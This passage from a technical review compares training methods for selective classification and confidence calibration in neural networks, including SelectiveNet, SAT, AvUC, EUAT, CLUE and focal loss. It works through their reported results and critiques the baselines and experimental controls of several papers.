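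In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison missing from the table. They trained networks with all three methods and ranked each network's answers twice, once by its own selection or abstain output and once by its softmax score. For Deep Gamblers and SAT, they computed the softmax score over the ordinary classes only. Both rankings contain the same answers, so any difference in results comes from the order.

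These are the error rates in percent on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, averaged over three runs:

| Network and score | 100% coverage | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax score | 14.32 | 8.96 | 4.99 | 2.83 | 1.08 |
| SelectiveNet, own output | 13.77 | 9.44 | 6.00 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| SelectiveNet, softmax score | 13.77 | 7.89 | 4.47 | 2.21 | 0.85 |
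| Deep Gamblers, own output | 13.49 | 8.42 | 5.21 | 3.30 | 1.55 |
| Deep Gamblers, softmax score | 13.49 | 8.11 | 4.52 | 2.58 | 1.31 |
| SAT, own output | 13.58 | 8.80 | 5.20 | 2.71 | 1.18 |
| SAT, softmax score | 13.58 | 8.04 | 4.46 | 2.33 | 0.88 |

For every method, the softmax score did better than the extra output at every coverage below 100%. At 80% coverage, even the ordinary network using its softmax score made fewer errors than any of the three methods using their extra outputs, although its lead over Deep Gamblers and SAT was within the variation between runs.

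Feng and colleagues conclude that the special training produces a better classifier, but that users should then discard the extra output the training was designed for and use the softmax score, which needs no retraining. They attribute the extra output's weakness to its separate parameters, which can fail on new images even when the classifier does not. In their examples, SelectiveNet accepted images on which its classifier was unsure and wrong, and declined others on which it was confident and right.

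At very low target coverages, SelectiveNet's classifier failed too. Its error rate was 49% at 20% coverage. At 10% coverage it was 99%, which is no better than guessing among 100 classes. Using the softmax score could not fix this. Feng and colleagues suspect that a low target lets the network ignore most of the training images with little increase in its loss.

According to the abstract, the softmax score is better on all datasets and at all coverages, but the paper's CIFAR-10 results for Deep Gamblers include exceptions. At 70% coverage, the error rate was 0.30% with the abstain output and 0.43% with the softmax score. That is about 21 mistakes against 30 among 7,000 images, which is weak evidence for either score. The listed standard deviations are all zero, which suggests a single run.

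### Does the training improve the order as well?

On ImageNet100, most of the remaining advantage comes from the SAT network's higher accuracy. When both networks use the softmax score at 80% coverage, the SAT network abstains on 74% of the inputs it would misclassify, and the ordinary network on 72%.

Results on smaller images point to a larger effect on the order. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023), in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, studied selective classification under privacy constraints and included ordinary training for comparison. They followed Feng and colleagues' advice and used the softmax score for SAT and SelectiveNet. Without privacy constraints, the area between the accuracy-coverage curve and the perfect-ordering bound was:

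| Training method | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST (clothing) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| SelectiveNet | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| SAT | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

For accurate classifiers with equally good rankings, this area is roughly proportional to the error rate. Higher accuracy alone could therefore explain SAT's result on CIFAR-10 only if SAT had nearly halved the number of errors. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, it removed 11% of them. The networks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that learning to abstain can also improve how the softmax scores rank predictions. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that SAT reduced the gap only slightly.

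### Feng and colleagues' entropy term

Feng and colleagues also add a term to the training loss that penalises predictive entropy:

L_new = L + β · H(p)

The term makes the network more confident on every example, but its weight β is small, usually 0.01. Cross-entropy therefore still dominates, and Feng and colleagues expect the confidence of correct predictions to rise most. The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where a similar term lets the network learn from unlabeled examples. They see a parallel in selective classification, where the loss gives little weight to examples on which the network abstains.

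These are the error rates in percent for SAT networks:

| Dataset and coverage | Own output | Softmax score | Softmax score with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, 100% | 13.58 | 13.58 | 13.18 |
| ImageNet100, 80% | 5.20 | 4.46 | 3.90 |
| Stanford Cars, 100% | 37.68 | 37.68 | 32.49 |
| Stanford Cars, 70% | 21.34 | 20.70 | 15.84 |
| Food101, 100% | 16.41 | 16.41 | 16.32 |
| Food101, 70% | 4.89 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

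Much of the term's benefit again comes from higher accuracy. On Stanford Cars, the term lowered the error rate by 5.2 percentage points at full coverage and 4.9 points at 70% coverage. On Food101, a set of food photographs, it changed the error rate very little at either coverage, while switching to the softmax score removed over a quarter of the errors at 70%. On ImageNet100, the term helped much less when the network kept its own abstain output, with an error rate of 5.03% at 80% coverage.

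These results concern selection only. In an overconfident network, a term that raises confidence everywhere could worsen calibration.

### SYNC loss: training the selector to match the softmax score

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, accept that the softmax score is the better guide and use it to train SelectiveNet's selection head. They add the term

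μ · (g − (max p_k)^γ)²

to the loss, which pulls the selection output g towards a power of the softmax score. With γ = 1, the target is the softmax score itself. A higher γ lowers the target, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.57 at γ = 2.5, but the order of the targets stays the same. The term also affects the prediction head, by pulling its softmax score towards g.

If a selection head matched its target perfectly, it would rank answers exactly as the softmax score does. It can select better than the softmax score only if its output differs from the target in useful ways, for example because the original SelectiveNet loss still influences it.

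Mishra and colleagues repeated Feng and colleagues' swap of scores. These are the error rates in percent at γ = 1:

| Dataset and coverage | SelectiveNet, softmax score | SYNC, softmax score | SYNC, own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 90% | 15.69 | 15.17 | 14.79 |
| ImageNet-100, 70% | 8.45 | 8.95 | 7.33 |
| ImageNet-100, 50% | 4.51 | 5.60 | 3.25 |
| ImageNet-100, 20% | 0.93 | 2.33 | 1.27 |
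| CIFAR-100, 90% | 16.40 | 15.82 | 16.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 8.90 | 8.60 | 10.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 6.43 | 5.95 | 8.90 |
| Stanford Cars, 70% | 23.08 | 23.05 | 22.72 |
| Stanford Cars, 50% | 15.43 | 15.17 | 15.26 |

The results on ImageNet-100 are the best evidence that a trained selection output can be worth keeping. SYNC's selection output beat its softmax score at every coverage from 20% to 90%. Part of that lead arises because SYNC's softmax score was a worse selector than SelectiveNet's at coverages of 80% and below. But SYNC's selection output also beat SelectiveNet's softmax score at coverages from 30% to 90%.

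Results on CIFAR-100 support Feng and colleagues. The softmax score did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on the same network, across three values of γ and four coverages from 60% to 90%. On Stanford Cars, the two scores were nearly tied.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the softmax score is better calibrated during training on ImageNet-100, which would make it a better target. They also point out that SelectiveNet's original loss gives the selection head little training signal once the network classifies nearly all training images correctly. The new term does not fully avoid this problem, because by then the softmax score is also close to 1 on most training images.

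The experiments cannot settle the dispute because they omit two comparisons. They do not include SAT, Feng and colleagues' preferred method, and they report the ordinary cross-entropy network only at full coverage, so they cannot show whether SYNC selects better than that network's softmax score. At least one baseline also looks weak. On ImageNet-100, using Deep Gamblers' abstain output to decline a fifth of the images lowered the error rate only from 20.8% to 19.1%, whereas in Feng and colleagues' experiments it fell from 13.5% to 5.2%.

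## Losses that treat correct and wrong examples differently

Several training methods teach a network where it errs without adding an extra output. They keep the ordinary class probabilities but check whether the current prediction for each training example is right. The loss then favours low uncertainty on right predictions and high uncertainty on wrong ones.

In *An Uncertainty-aware Loss Function for Training Neural Networks with Calibrated Predictions*, Shamsi, Asgharnezhad and colleagues (2021) added predictive entropy to cross-entropy for networks that use Monte Carlo dropout. They reported less overlap between the uncertainties of right and wrong predictions. But the added term pushes entropy down on every example, including the wrong ones. When Mendes and colleagues tested cross-entropy plus entropy on four image datasets, its ECE was higher than that of plain cross-entropy on all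 four. On ImageNet it was 0.382, against 0.224.

### Accuracy versus uncertainty calibration

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, turned uncertainty accuracy into a loss. Their accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration loss, AvUC, is the negative logarithm of the share of predictions that are right and certain (TC) or wrong and uncertain (TU):

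AvUC = log(1 + (FU + FC) / (TC + TU))

It is zero when every prediction falls in one of the two desirable cells. Plain counts can't guide training, because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves them unchanged. Krishnan and Tickoo therefore replace each count with a sum of smooth quantities. Here p is the softmax score, u is the predictive entropy, and the function tanh squeezes u into the range from 0 to 1:

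| Cell | What each prediction in it adds |
|---|---|
| Right, certain (TC) | p · (1 − tanh u) |
| Right, uncertain (FU) | p · tanh u |
| Wrong, certain (FC) | (1 − p) · (1 − tanh u) |
| Wrong, uncertain (TU) | (1 − p) · tanh u |

A prediction counts as uncertain if its entropy is above a threshold. The network trains without AvUC for the first few passes. The threshold is then set halfway between the average entropy of the correct predictions and that of the wrong ones. From then on, AvUC is added to the usual loss with a weight of 3.

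The smooth version gives the least weight to the most confident mistakes. With two classes, a wrong answer given at 0.99 confidence adds 0.009 to FC, while one given at 0.9 adds 0.069. Lowering the confidence of such a mistake from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore increases the loss, as long as its entropy stays below the threshold. Cross-entropy falls with the same change, which probably limits the damage.

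Krishnan and Tickoo also made a post-hoc version, which uses AvUC instead of cross-entropy to choose the temperature in temperature scaling. These are the ECEs in percent for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, with and without image corruption:

| Method | Clean images | Medium corruption | Strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.6 | 18.3 | 31.5 |
| Temperature chosen with AvUC | 2.1 | 11.8 | 27.7 |
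| Training with AvUC | 3.4 | 11.4 | 23.2 |

On clean images, tuning a single parameter after training worked better than training with the AvUC loss, which had a clear advantage only when the images were heavily corrupted.

Krishnan and Tickoo's main experiments used Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight instead of a single value and average the predictions from 128 random draws of the weights. AvUC improved calibration on ImageNet photographs with the strongest corruption, cutting the average ECE of such a network from 0.119 to 0.054, compared with 0.088 for an ensemble of ordinary networks. Krishnan and Tickoo also plot how often wrong predictions count as uncertain, and AvUC does well there, but the AUROCs they report measure how well corrupted or unfamiliar images are separated from normal ones, not wrong predictions from right ones.

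### Ranking examples by their training history

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, train the order of the confidences directly. During training they record c, the share of passes so far in which the network classified an image correctly. If image i has a higher c than image j, their correctness ranking loss for the pair is

max(0, (c_i − c_j) − (κ_i − κ_j))

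where κ is the confidence, usually the softmax score. Suppose the network has been right about one image in 90% of passes and about another in 60%, and its current confidences are 0.95 and 0.85. The confidences differ by 0.10 but should differ by at least 0.30, so the loss is 0.20. Each image forms a pair with the next one in its batch, which adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

Recording how often the network classifies each training image correctly helps with the shortage of errors that hampers confidence heads. If the network gets an image wrong in the first 60 passes and right in the next 240, the fraction of correct passes, c, is 0.8. The loss still pushes the network to be less confident on that image than on one it always got right, even though it now classifies both correctly. Moon and colleagues found that images with a low c tended to show only part of an object, or an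 object mixed up with others.

They trained each network for 300 passes and averaged five runs. In each cell, the first figure is for cross-entropy alone and the second is for cross-entropy plus the ranking loss:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy (%) | Excess AURC × 1,000 | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.7, 93.8 | 5.1, 4.8 | 5.2, 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 94.1, 94.0 | 7.3, 4.2 | 4.5, 1.2 |
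| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 73.5, 74.1 | 38.6, 34.8 | 19.8, 13.9 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 75.4, 76.8 | 38.6, 32.6 | 12.7, 8.6 |
| SVHN, ResNet-110 | 96.5, 96.8 | 7.4, 3.7 | 2.8, 0.9 |

With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, excess AURC fell by 43% while accuracy hardly changed, which is good evidence that the confidence scores ranked predictions better. With VGG-16 on the same dataset, the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 the networks remained poorly calibrated, and Monte Carlo dropout had a much lower ECE (3.4% with VGG-16).

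In Moon and colleagues' table, their ranking loss has the best AURC in six of nine comparisons with methods that need several predictions or saved copies of the network. They write that it was best in seven, and the seventh is nearly a tie. A full ensemble was still better. On CIFAR-100, five ordinary DenseNets had an AURC of 0.047, against 0.062 for one network trained with the ranking loss. Training all five with the ranking loss, at half its usual weight, lowered the AURC only to 0.046. Moon and colleagues halved the weight because they suspected that the full weight made the five networks too similar.

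### Separating the averages

A simpler approach compares the average uncertainty of right and wrong predictions in each batch. Liang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CURVE*, use such a term in a network that judges from driving video whether a collision occurs. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each logit, and the standard deviation serves as the uncertainty. If u_right and u_wrong are the two averages, the added loss is

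max(0, u_right − u_wrong + 0.1) + max(0, 0.5 − u_wrong)

The first part is a hinge loss that is zero when the average uncertainty on wrong answers is at least 0.1 higher than on correct ones. The second part keeps the average uncertainty on wrong answers from falling below 0.5.

The averages can satisfy both conditions even when some individual mistakes have low uncertainty. Suppose every right answer has an uncertainty of 0.4, and three mistakes have 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The mistakes average 0.6, so the loss is zero, even though the third mistake has a lower uncertainty than every right answer. The correctness ranking loss could penalise this case because it compares individual examples.

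Liang and colleagues support their loss term with plots in which wrong predictions have clearly higher uncertainty than correct ones, both on familiar scenes and on a simulated dataset that the network had not trained on. They describe the network as well calibrated, but these plots don't show whether its stated error rates match its actual ones. The simulated dataset has 91 sequences and the network's accuracy on it was 68.1%, so the plot for wrong predictions is based on 29 mistakes. They report no experiment in which only the loss term was removed.

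### Error-driven uncertainty aware training

Error-driven uncertainty aware training (EUAT), which Mendes and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the sign of the entropy term. With H for predictive entropy, the loss is

- cross-entropy + H if the network classifies the example correctly,
- cross-entropy − H if it classifies it wrongly.

H comes from Monte Carlo dropout. The procedure is as follows:

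1. Train the network with cross-entropy for 30 passes.
2. Lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of 1,000.
3. Classify the whole training set and split it into right and wrong examples.
4. Keep all the wrong examples and draw an equal number of right ones, taking account of their classes.
5. Train on batches that are half right and half wrong.
6. Return to step 3 and repeat until the network has trained on as much data as in another 30 passes.

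On a wrong example, cross-entropy pushes the probability of the true class toward 1, while the entropy term pushes all classes toward equal probability. With two classes, the sum of the two terms is lowest when the true class has a probability of 0.78. With ten, it is lowest at 0.48, with about 0.06 for each of the other classes. The network therefore still learns the correct label. Once its prediction is right, the next split puts the example in the set of correct examples, and the entropy term changes sign.

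The shortage of errors affects EUAT too. At a training accuracy of 99% on CIFAR-10, each round uses only 500 misclassified images and 500 correctly classified ones, and 50 rounds make up one pass. Mendes and colleagues attribute their larger gains on harder datasets to the larger number of errors there.

### What balanced sampling does

Drawing equal numbers of right and wrong examples changes which predictions become sharper. Let q be the chance that the network's answer on an input is right, and suppose for now that every round brings a fresh label for that input. Let a be the training accuracy, which is above 1/2. The procedure keeps every wrong example but only a fraction (1 − a)/a of the right ones. On average, the entropy of the prediction therefore enters the loss with the weight

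q · (1 − a)/a − (1 − q) = (q − a)/a

A positive weight lowers the entropy and a negative one raises it. The loss thus sharpens predictions whose chance of being right is above the training accuracy and flattens the rest. Without balancing, the weight would be q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and the loss would sharpen every prediction that is more likely right than wrong. These are the weights at a training accuracy of 90%:

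| Chance of being right | Weight with balancing | Weight without balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | −0.44 | 0 |

This should help ranking, because predictions with an above-average chance of being right move away from those with a below-average chance. It can also distort calibration, because the turning point is the network's overall accuracy, which doesn't depend on whether a particular confidence was too high or too low.

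The cross-entropy term also distorts the confidence. At a training accuracy of 90%, the procedure drops eight of every nine correctly classified examples, which divides the odds of being right by nine. In a two-class problem, if an input has a 90% chance of a right answer, its odds fall from 9 to 1 to even, so the loss pulls the confidence towards 0.5. If the chance is 99%, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, and cross-entropy alone would be lowest at a confidence of 0.917. The entropy term raises this to 0.98.

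Real training reuses the same labels, so an image that the network has memorised counts as correct every time. The argument therefore applies only to the extent that similar images share the network's features. Because the learning rate is low, the network may also move only part of the way to these values.

### Results for EUAT

Mendes and colleagues compared EUAT with several alternatives, including isotonic regression, a post-hoc method that fits a non-decreasing curve to the confidences, and CALS, a loss that softens confidence on every example. The uAUC is the area under the curve that they report alongside uncertainty accuracy. These are their results for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100:

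| Method | Uncertainty accuracy | uAUC | Correlation with residuals | ECE | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.794 | 0.774 | 0.546 | 0.235 | 29.6 |
| Cross-entropy plus entropy | 0.779 | 0.740 | 0.518 | 0.252 | 30.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.787 | 0.836 | 0.580 | 0.146 | 31.2 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.742 | 0.696 | 0.466 | 0.294 | 33.2 |
| CALS | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.589 | 0.114 | 26.4 |
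| EUAT | 0.858 | 0.891 | 0.711 | 0.162 | 27.3 |

EUAT was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, while CALS was better calibrated and slightly more accurate. EUAT also had the highest uAUC on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, its uAUC was 0.796, compared with 0.676 for cross-entropy and 0.734 for the ensemble. Mendes and colleagues computed uncertainty and confidence from normalised entropy, so their ECEs may not be comparable with those computed from softmax scores.

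Another of their experiments shows more clearly the split between ranking and calibration expected from the sampling argument. They trained networks on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors, and tested them on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the networks trained with cross-entropy were already well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.011 and 0.009. EUAT worsened calibration, raising the ECEs to 0.031 and 0.030, but improved the uAUC from 0.898 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.893 to 0.947 on SVHN.

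A two-class test supports the same conclusion. The network decided whether a CIFAR-10 image shows a cat, and Mendes and colleagues then reversed every answer whose uncertainty was above a threshold. This lowered the error rate from 15.2% to 13.9% for EUAT and raised it from 15.2% to 22.1% for cross-entropy. EUAT's gain means that the reversed answers were wrong more often than right, so the method does concentrate mistakes among its most uncertain answers. Mendes and colleagues present the gain as evidence of better uncertainty, but reversing answers can't help a calibrated two-class classifier, because even its least confident answers are right at least half the time.

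### Weak baselines

EUAT's advantage may be smaller than reported, because the baselines it was compared with had high error rates. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy misclassified 51.3% of the images, about twice the error rate of a fully trained ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the baselines' error rates were 10.3% and 29.6%. The cross-entropy networks that Moon and colleagues trained had error rates of only 5–6% and 25–27% on those two datasets, though their designs were different.

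The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Moon and colleagues trained for 300 passes and lowered the rate tenfold twice. Mendes and colleagues trained for 60 passes, and their paper mentions a lower rate only for EUAT's second phase. A large drop late in training usually improves accuracy whatever the loss. If the baselines stayed at the original rate, some of EUAT's reduction in the ImageNet error rate, from 51.3% to 43.9%, would come from the lower rate. The comparison lacks a control network that gets the same drop after 30 passes but continues with cross-entropy. A second control, with balanced sampling but no entropy term, would show what the change of sign contributes.

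Higher accuracy does not fully explain EUAT's higher uAUC. On SVHN, both EUAT and cross-entropy had an error rate of 4.7%, but EUAT's uAUC was 0.927 and cross-entropy's was 0.841. The smaller steps could still have affected the confidences, so this comparison needs the same controls.

The ensemble in the EUAT experiments also looks too weak. Averaging five networks normally improves accuracy, and it raised the accuracy of Moon and colleagues' DenseNets on CIFAR-100 from 75.4% to 80.3%. But the EUAT ensemble's error rate on CIFAR-100 was 3.6 percentage points higher than a single network's. In their later paper on CLUE, Mendes and colleagues report that the ensemble took 1,407 seconds per training pass, 2.2 times as long as one network. Five networks should take about five times as long, so each member probably got less training.

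How the best results were chosen is also unclear. In the first version of the EUAT paper, Mendes and colleagues wrote that they took the calibration data from the test set and reported the best value of each measure. In the later version they describe choosing on validation data instead, but the main results are identical to those in the first. If the choice did involve test data, all the figures are somewhat optimistic, especially those for the method whose results vary most during training.

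### CLUE: matching entropy to the loss

Mendes and colleagues followed EUAT in 2025 with CLUE, which does not sort examples into right and wrong. It asks the uncertainty u, here the predictive entropy, to match the loss on each example:

L = α · ℓ + (1 − α) · (ℓ − u)²

where ℓ is the cross-entropy and α is a weight between 0 and 1. As with EUAT, the network first trains with cross-entropy alone.

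The squared term still treats right and wrong answers very differently. Suppose a two-class network assigns probability 0.99 to its answer, so its entropy is 0.056. If the answer is right, the cross-entropy is 0.010 and the squared gap between cross-entropy and entropy is 0.002. If it is wrong, the cross-entropy is 4.6 and the squared gap is 20.7. The penalty for confident mistakes is therefore much larger than under cross-entropy alone.

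But a network can also make the squared term zero without learning anything. If it gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, its cross-entropy and entropy are both log 10, or 2.30, whatever the label, so the gap between them is zero on every example. Only the cross-entropy term rules out this solution. With two classes, the same problem occurs when the network predicts one half, and it also affects loss heads.

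The term also penalises correct probabilities. Suppose the true chances of two classes are 0.7 and 0.3 and the network outputs exactly those. The entropy is 0.61, which equals the average loss, but the loss on a single example is either 0.36 or 1.20. The squared gap therefore averages 0.15, whereas outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would give zero. With α = 0.5, the total loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.57 instead of 0.70. For a true chance of 0.95, it is lowest at about 0.84. The more predictable input still gets the higher confidence in this example, but both confidences are too low, so the combined loss is not proper. In an overconfident network, lowering confidence in this way may bring the outputs closer to the true probabilities. The size of the reduction depends on α, and the paper does not give its value.

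These are the main results, which the paper rounds to two decimals, with training times:

| Dataset and measure | Cross-entropy | CALS | EUAT | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, uAUC | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100, seconds per pass | 641 | 653 | 1,214 | 750 |
| ImageNet, uAUC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
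| ImageNet, seconds per pass | 3,844 | 3,913 | 9,882 | 7,239 |
| SVHN, uAUC | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| SVHN, seconds per pass | 344 | 364 | 5,377 | 419 |

CLUE separated right and wrong answers about as well as EUAT on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but less well on SVHN. Its uncertainty had the highest correlation with residuals on all four image datasets, a measure close to its training objective. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, CLUE and EUAT had almost the same ECE (0.142 and 0.143, against 0.292 for cross-entropy), but EUAT had a higher uAUC and made fewer errors.

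CLUE took 17% to 88% longer per pass than cross-entropy, and EUAT took at least 89% longer. EUAT probably took so long on SVHN because the network made few training errors there. Each round then supplies little data, but the method still has to reclassify the whole training set before the next round.

The repeated dropout predictions do not appear to be the main source of CLUE's extra computing time, although Mendes and colleagues say they are. In their ImageNet timings, a pass with CLUE took 73% longer than one with cross-entropy even with a single prediction per image, and going from one prediction to twenty lengthened the pass by only 10%. The extra predictions also brought little benefit for classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the uAUC was 0.87 with either one prediction or twenty.

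Mendes and colleagues also trained language models with CLUE, using a single prediction to save time. On English-to-French translation, CLUE raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.206 to 0.242, and each pass took only 2% longer. Discarding the least certain translations also improved quality more than it did with ordinary training.

Most of the CLUE paper's baseline figures for the image datasets match those in the EUAT paper after rounding, including the ImageNet error rate of 51%, so the same doubts apply to CLUE's advantage over cross-entropy. Neither paper uses AvUC or the correctness ranking loss as a baseline, although both losses date from 2020 and the ranking loss produced improvements in networks with much lower error rates.

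## Losses that soften confidence on every example

EUAT and CLUE focus especially on the examples a network gets wrong. An older group of losses limits confidence on every training example, because standard networks tend to be overconfident. *Selective Learning* (2024) notes that these losses minimise the classification loss while raising predictive entropy, and that they apply the same penalty however hard an example is. They usually improve calibration, but one of them, label smoothing, makes confidence considerably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

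### What each loss does to a confident prediction

Label smoothing changes the training target. With K classes, the target for class k becomes

(1 − α) · y_k + α/K

where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01.

The entropy bonus keeps the ordinary label but subtracts a multiple of the predictive entropy from the cross-entropy, so the loss is cross-entropy − β · H(p). Feng and colleagues use an entropy term with the opposite sign.

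Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network fits the example:

−(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

where p_y is the probability of the labelled class. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, cite a result that links it to the entropy bonus: focal loss is never smaller than cross-entropy − γ · H(p). Mukhoti and colleagues also proposed a sample-dependent version, which uses γ = 5 when p_y is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. At p_y = 0.1, it pushes the labelled class's logit up 1.35 times as hard as cross-entropy does, so it holds back only on examples that the network already fits.

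The Brier loss is the sum of squared differences, Σ (p_k − y_k)². Like cross-entropy, it is a proper loss.

Suppose a ten-class network gives its answer a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the other classes. The table shows how hard one training step pushes the answer's logit, with a plus sign for up. The last column is for a two-class problem and gives the confidence that minimizes expected loss when the answer's true probability of being correct is 0.99.

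| Loss | Label agrees | Label disagrees | Best confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.010 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | −0.080 | −0.98 | 0.94 |
| Entropy bonus, β = 0.2 | −0.003 | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | +0.00000004 | −1.01 | 0.78 |
| Brier loss | +0.0002 | −0.02 | 0.99 |

Label smoothing and the entropy bonus pull confidence back down even when the prediction matches the label, while focal loss only stops raising it. Focal loss is not strictly proper, so the confidence that minimizes it is far below the true probability. The Brier loss is minimized at the true probability, but it corrects a confident mistake about 45 times more weakly than cross-entropy.

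### Penalties based on calibration

Another approach is to measure miscalibration on each training batch and add it to the loss. ECE itself is awkward for this, because it jumps when a prediction crosses the border of a bin. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain proposed the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) in 2018, which compares predictions in pairs instead:

MMCE² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − κ_i)(c_j − κ_j) · k(κ_i, κ_j)

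Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, κ is the confidence, and k is 1 when two predictions have equal confidence and falls as their confidences move apart. If 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.99 and 90 are right, the MMCE is 0.09. Lowering any one of these confidences reduces the MMCE by the same amount, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the network has memorised the batch and all 100 are right, the penalty pushes the confidence up, so it does not counteract overfitting.

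Soft-binned ECE assigns each prediction partly to every bin. A prediction with confidence κ belongs to bin b with a share proportional to exp(−(κ − ξ_b)² / T), where ξ_b is the centre of the bin and a larger T spreads the prediction more evenly across bins. A prediction with confidence 0.99 counts mostly towards the top bin, and the loss pulls its confidence towards that bin's accuracy.

CALS, the baseline that did well in Mendes and colleagues' experiments, penalises gaps between logits rather than a calibration measure. In simplified form it adds

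Σ_k λ_k · max(0, z_max − z_k − m)

to the cross-entropy, where m is a margin and training adjusts a separate weight λ_k for each class. In the ten-class example, a confidence of 0.99 means that the top logit is 6.8 above the others. A margin of 6 penalises that gap, while a margin of 10 has no effect until the confidence reaches 0.9996.

### Less for temperature scaling to gain

Temperature scaling also softens every prediction, without retraining. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) finds that training with soft labels has nearly the same effect, because it shrinks the network's internal features and therefore its logits.

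Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the two are combined. They trained networks on three image datasets and on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts, and measured ECE before and after temperature scaling. These are their averages over five runs, in percent:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03, then 0.72 | 1.84, then 1.35 | 1.01, then 0.80 |
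| CIFAR-10 | 6.43, then 0.95 | 2.72, then 2.54 | 3.00, then 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53, then 1.35 | 2.27, then 1.37 | 2.34, then 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82, then 3.11 | 5.85, then 5.22 | 3.82, then 3.77 |

Cross-entropy was worst on every dataset before temperature scaling and best of the three on every dataset after it, although its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. A fourth method, which penalizes the size of the logits, did better than cross-entropy on 20 Newsgroups, with a final ECE of 2.71.

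To explain this, Wang and colleagues recorded when the network learned each training image without later forgetting it. Images learned late are usually harder. After training with cross-entropy, early-learned and late-learned images differed in their largest logits. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed the logits into a narrow range where the two groups were hard to tell apart. Rescaling the logits with a single temperature cannot restore the lost difference.

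They also tried the opposite of focal loss, −(1 + p_y)^γ log p_y, which gives more weight to confident examples. It made the raw confidences worse in most cases, but after temperature scaling it beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 was best on 20 Newsgroups after temperature scaling.

A weakness of the experiment is that Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each softening loss by its ECE on the test data before temperature scaling. This makes the first figure in each pair look better, but a weaker setting might have improved the second, as the result for γ = 1 suggests. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) similarly found that, for networks that predict numbers rather than classes, no regularisation method significantly improved calibration further once the networks had post-hoc calibration.

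### Better calibration, worse error detection

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, asked whether calibrated confidence is better at finding mistakes. They tested several training methods known to improve calibration, including mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, extended the study to methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. One of these was LogitNorm, Wei and colleagues' remedy for growing logits, which trains on logit vectors of fixed length. These are the later paper's results for a 110-layer ResNet:

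| Training method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | AUROC, CIFAR-10 (%) | AURC × 1,000, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.30 | 90.13 | 9.52 | 84.91 |
| Mixup | 94.69 | 86.21 | 16.27 | 84.60 |
| Label smoothing | 93.86 | 81.41 | 25.89 | 82.40 |
| Focal loss | 93.87 | 90.66 | 9.89 | 84.63 |
| LogitNorm | 92.64 | 88.82 | 12.57 | 79.56 |

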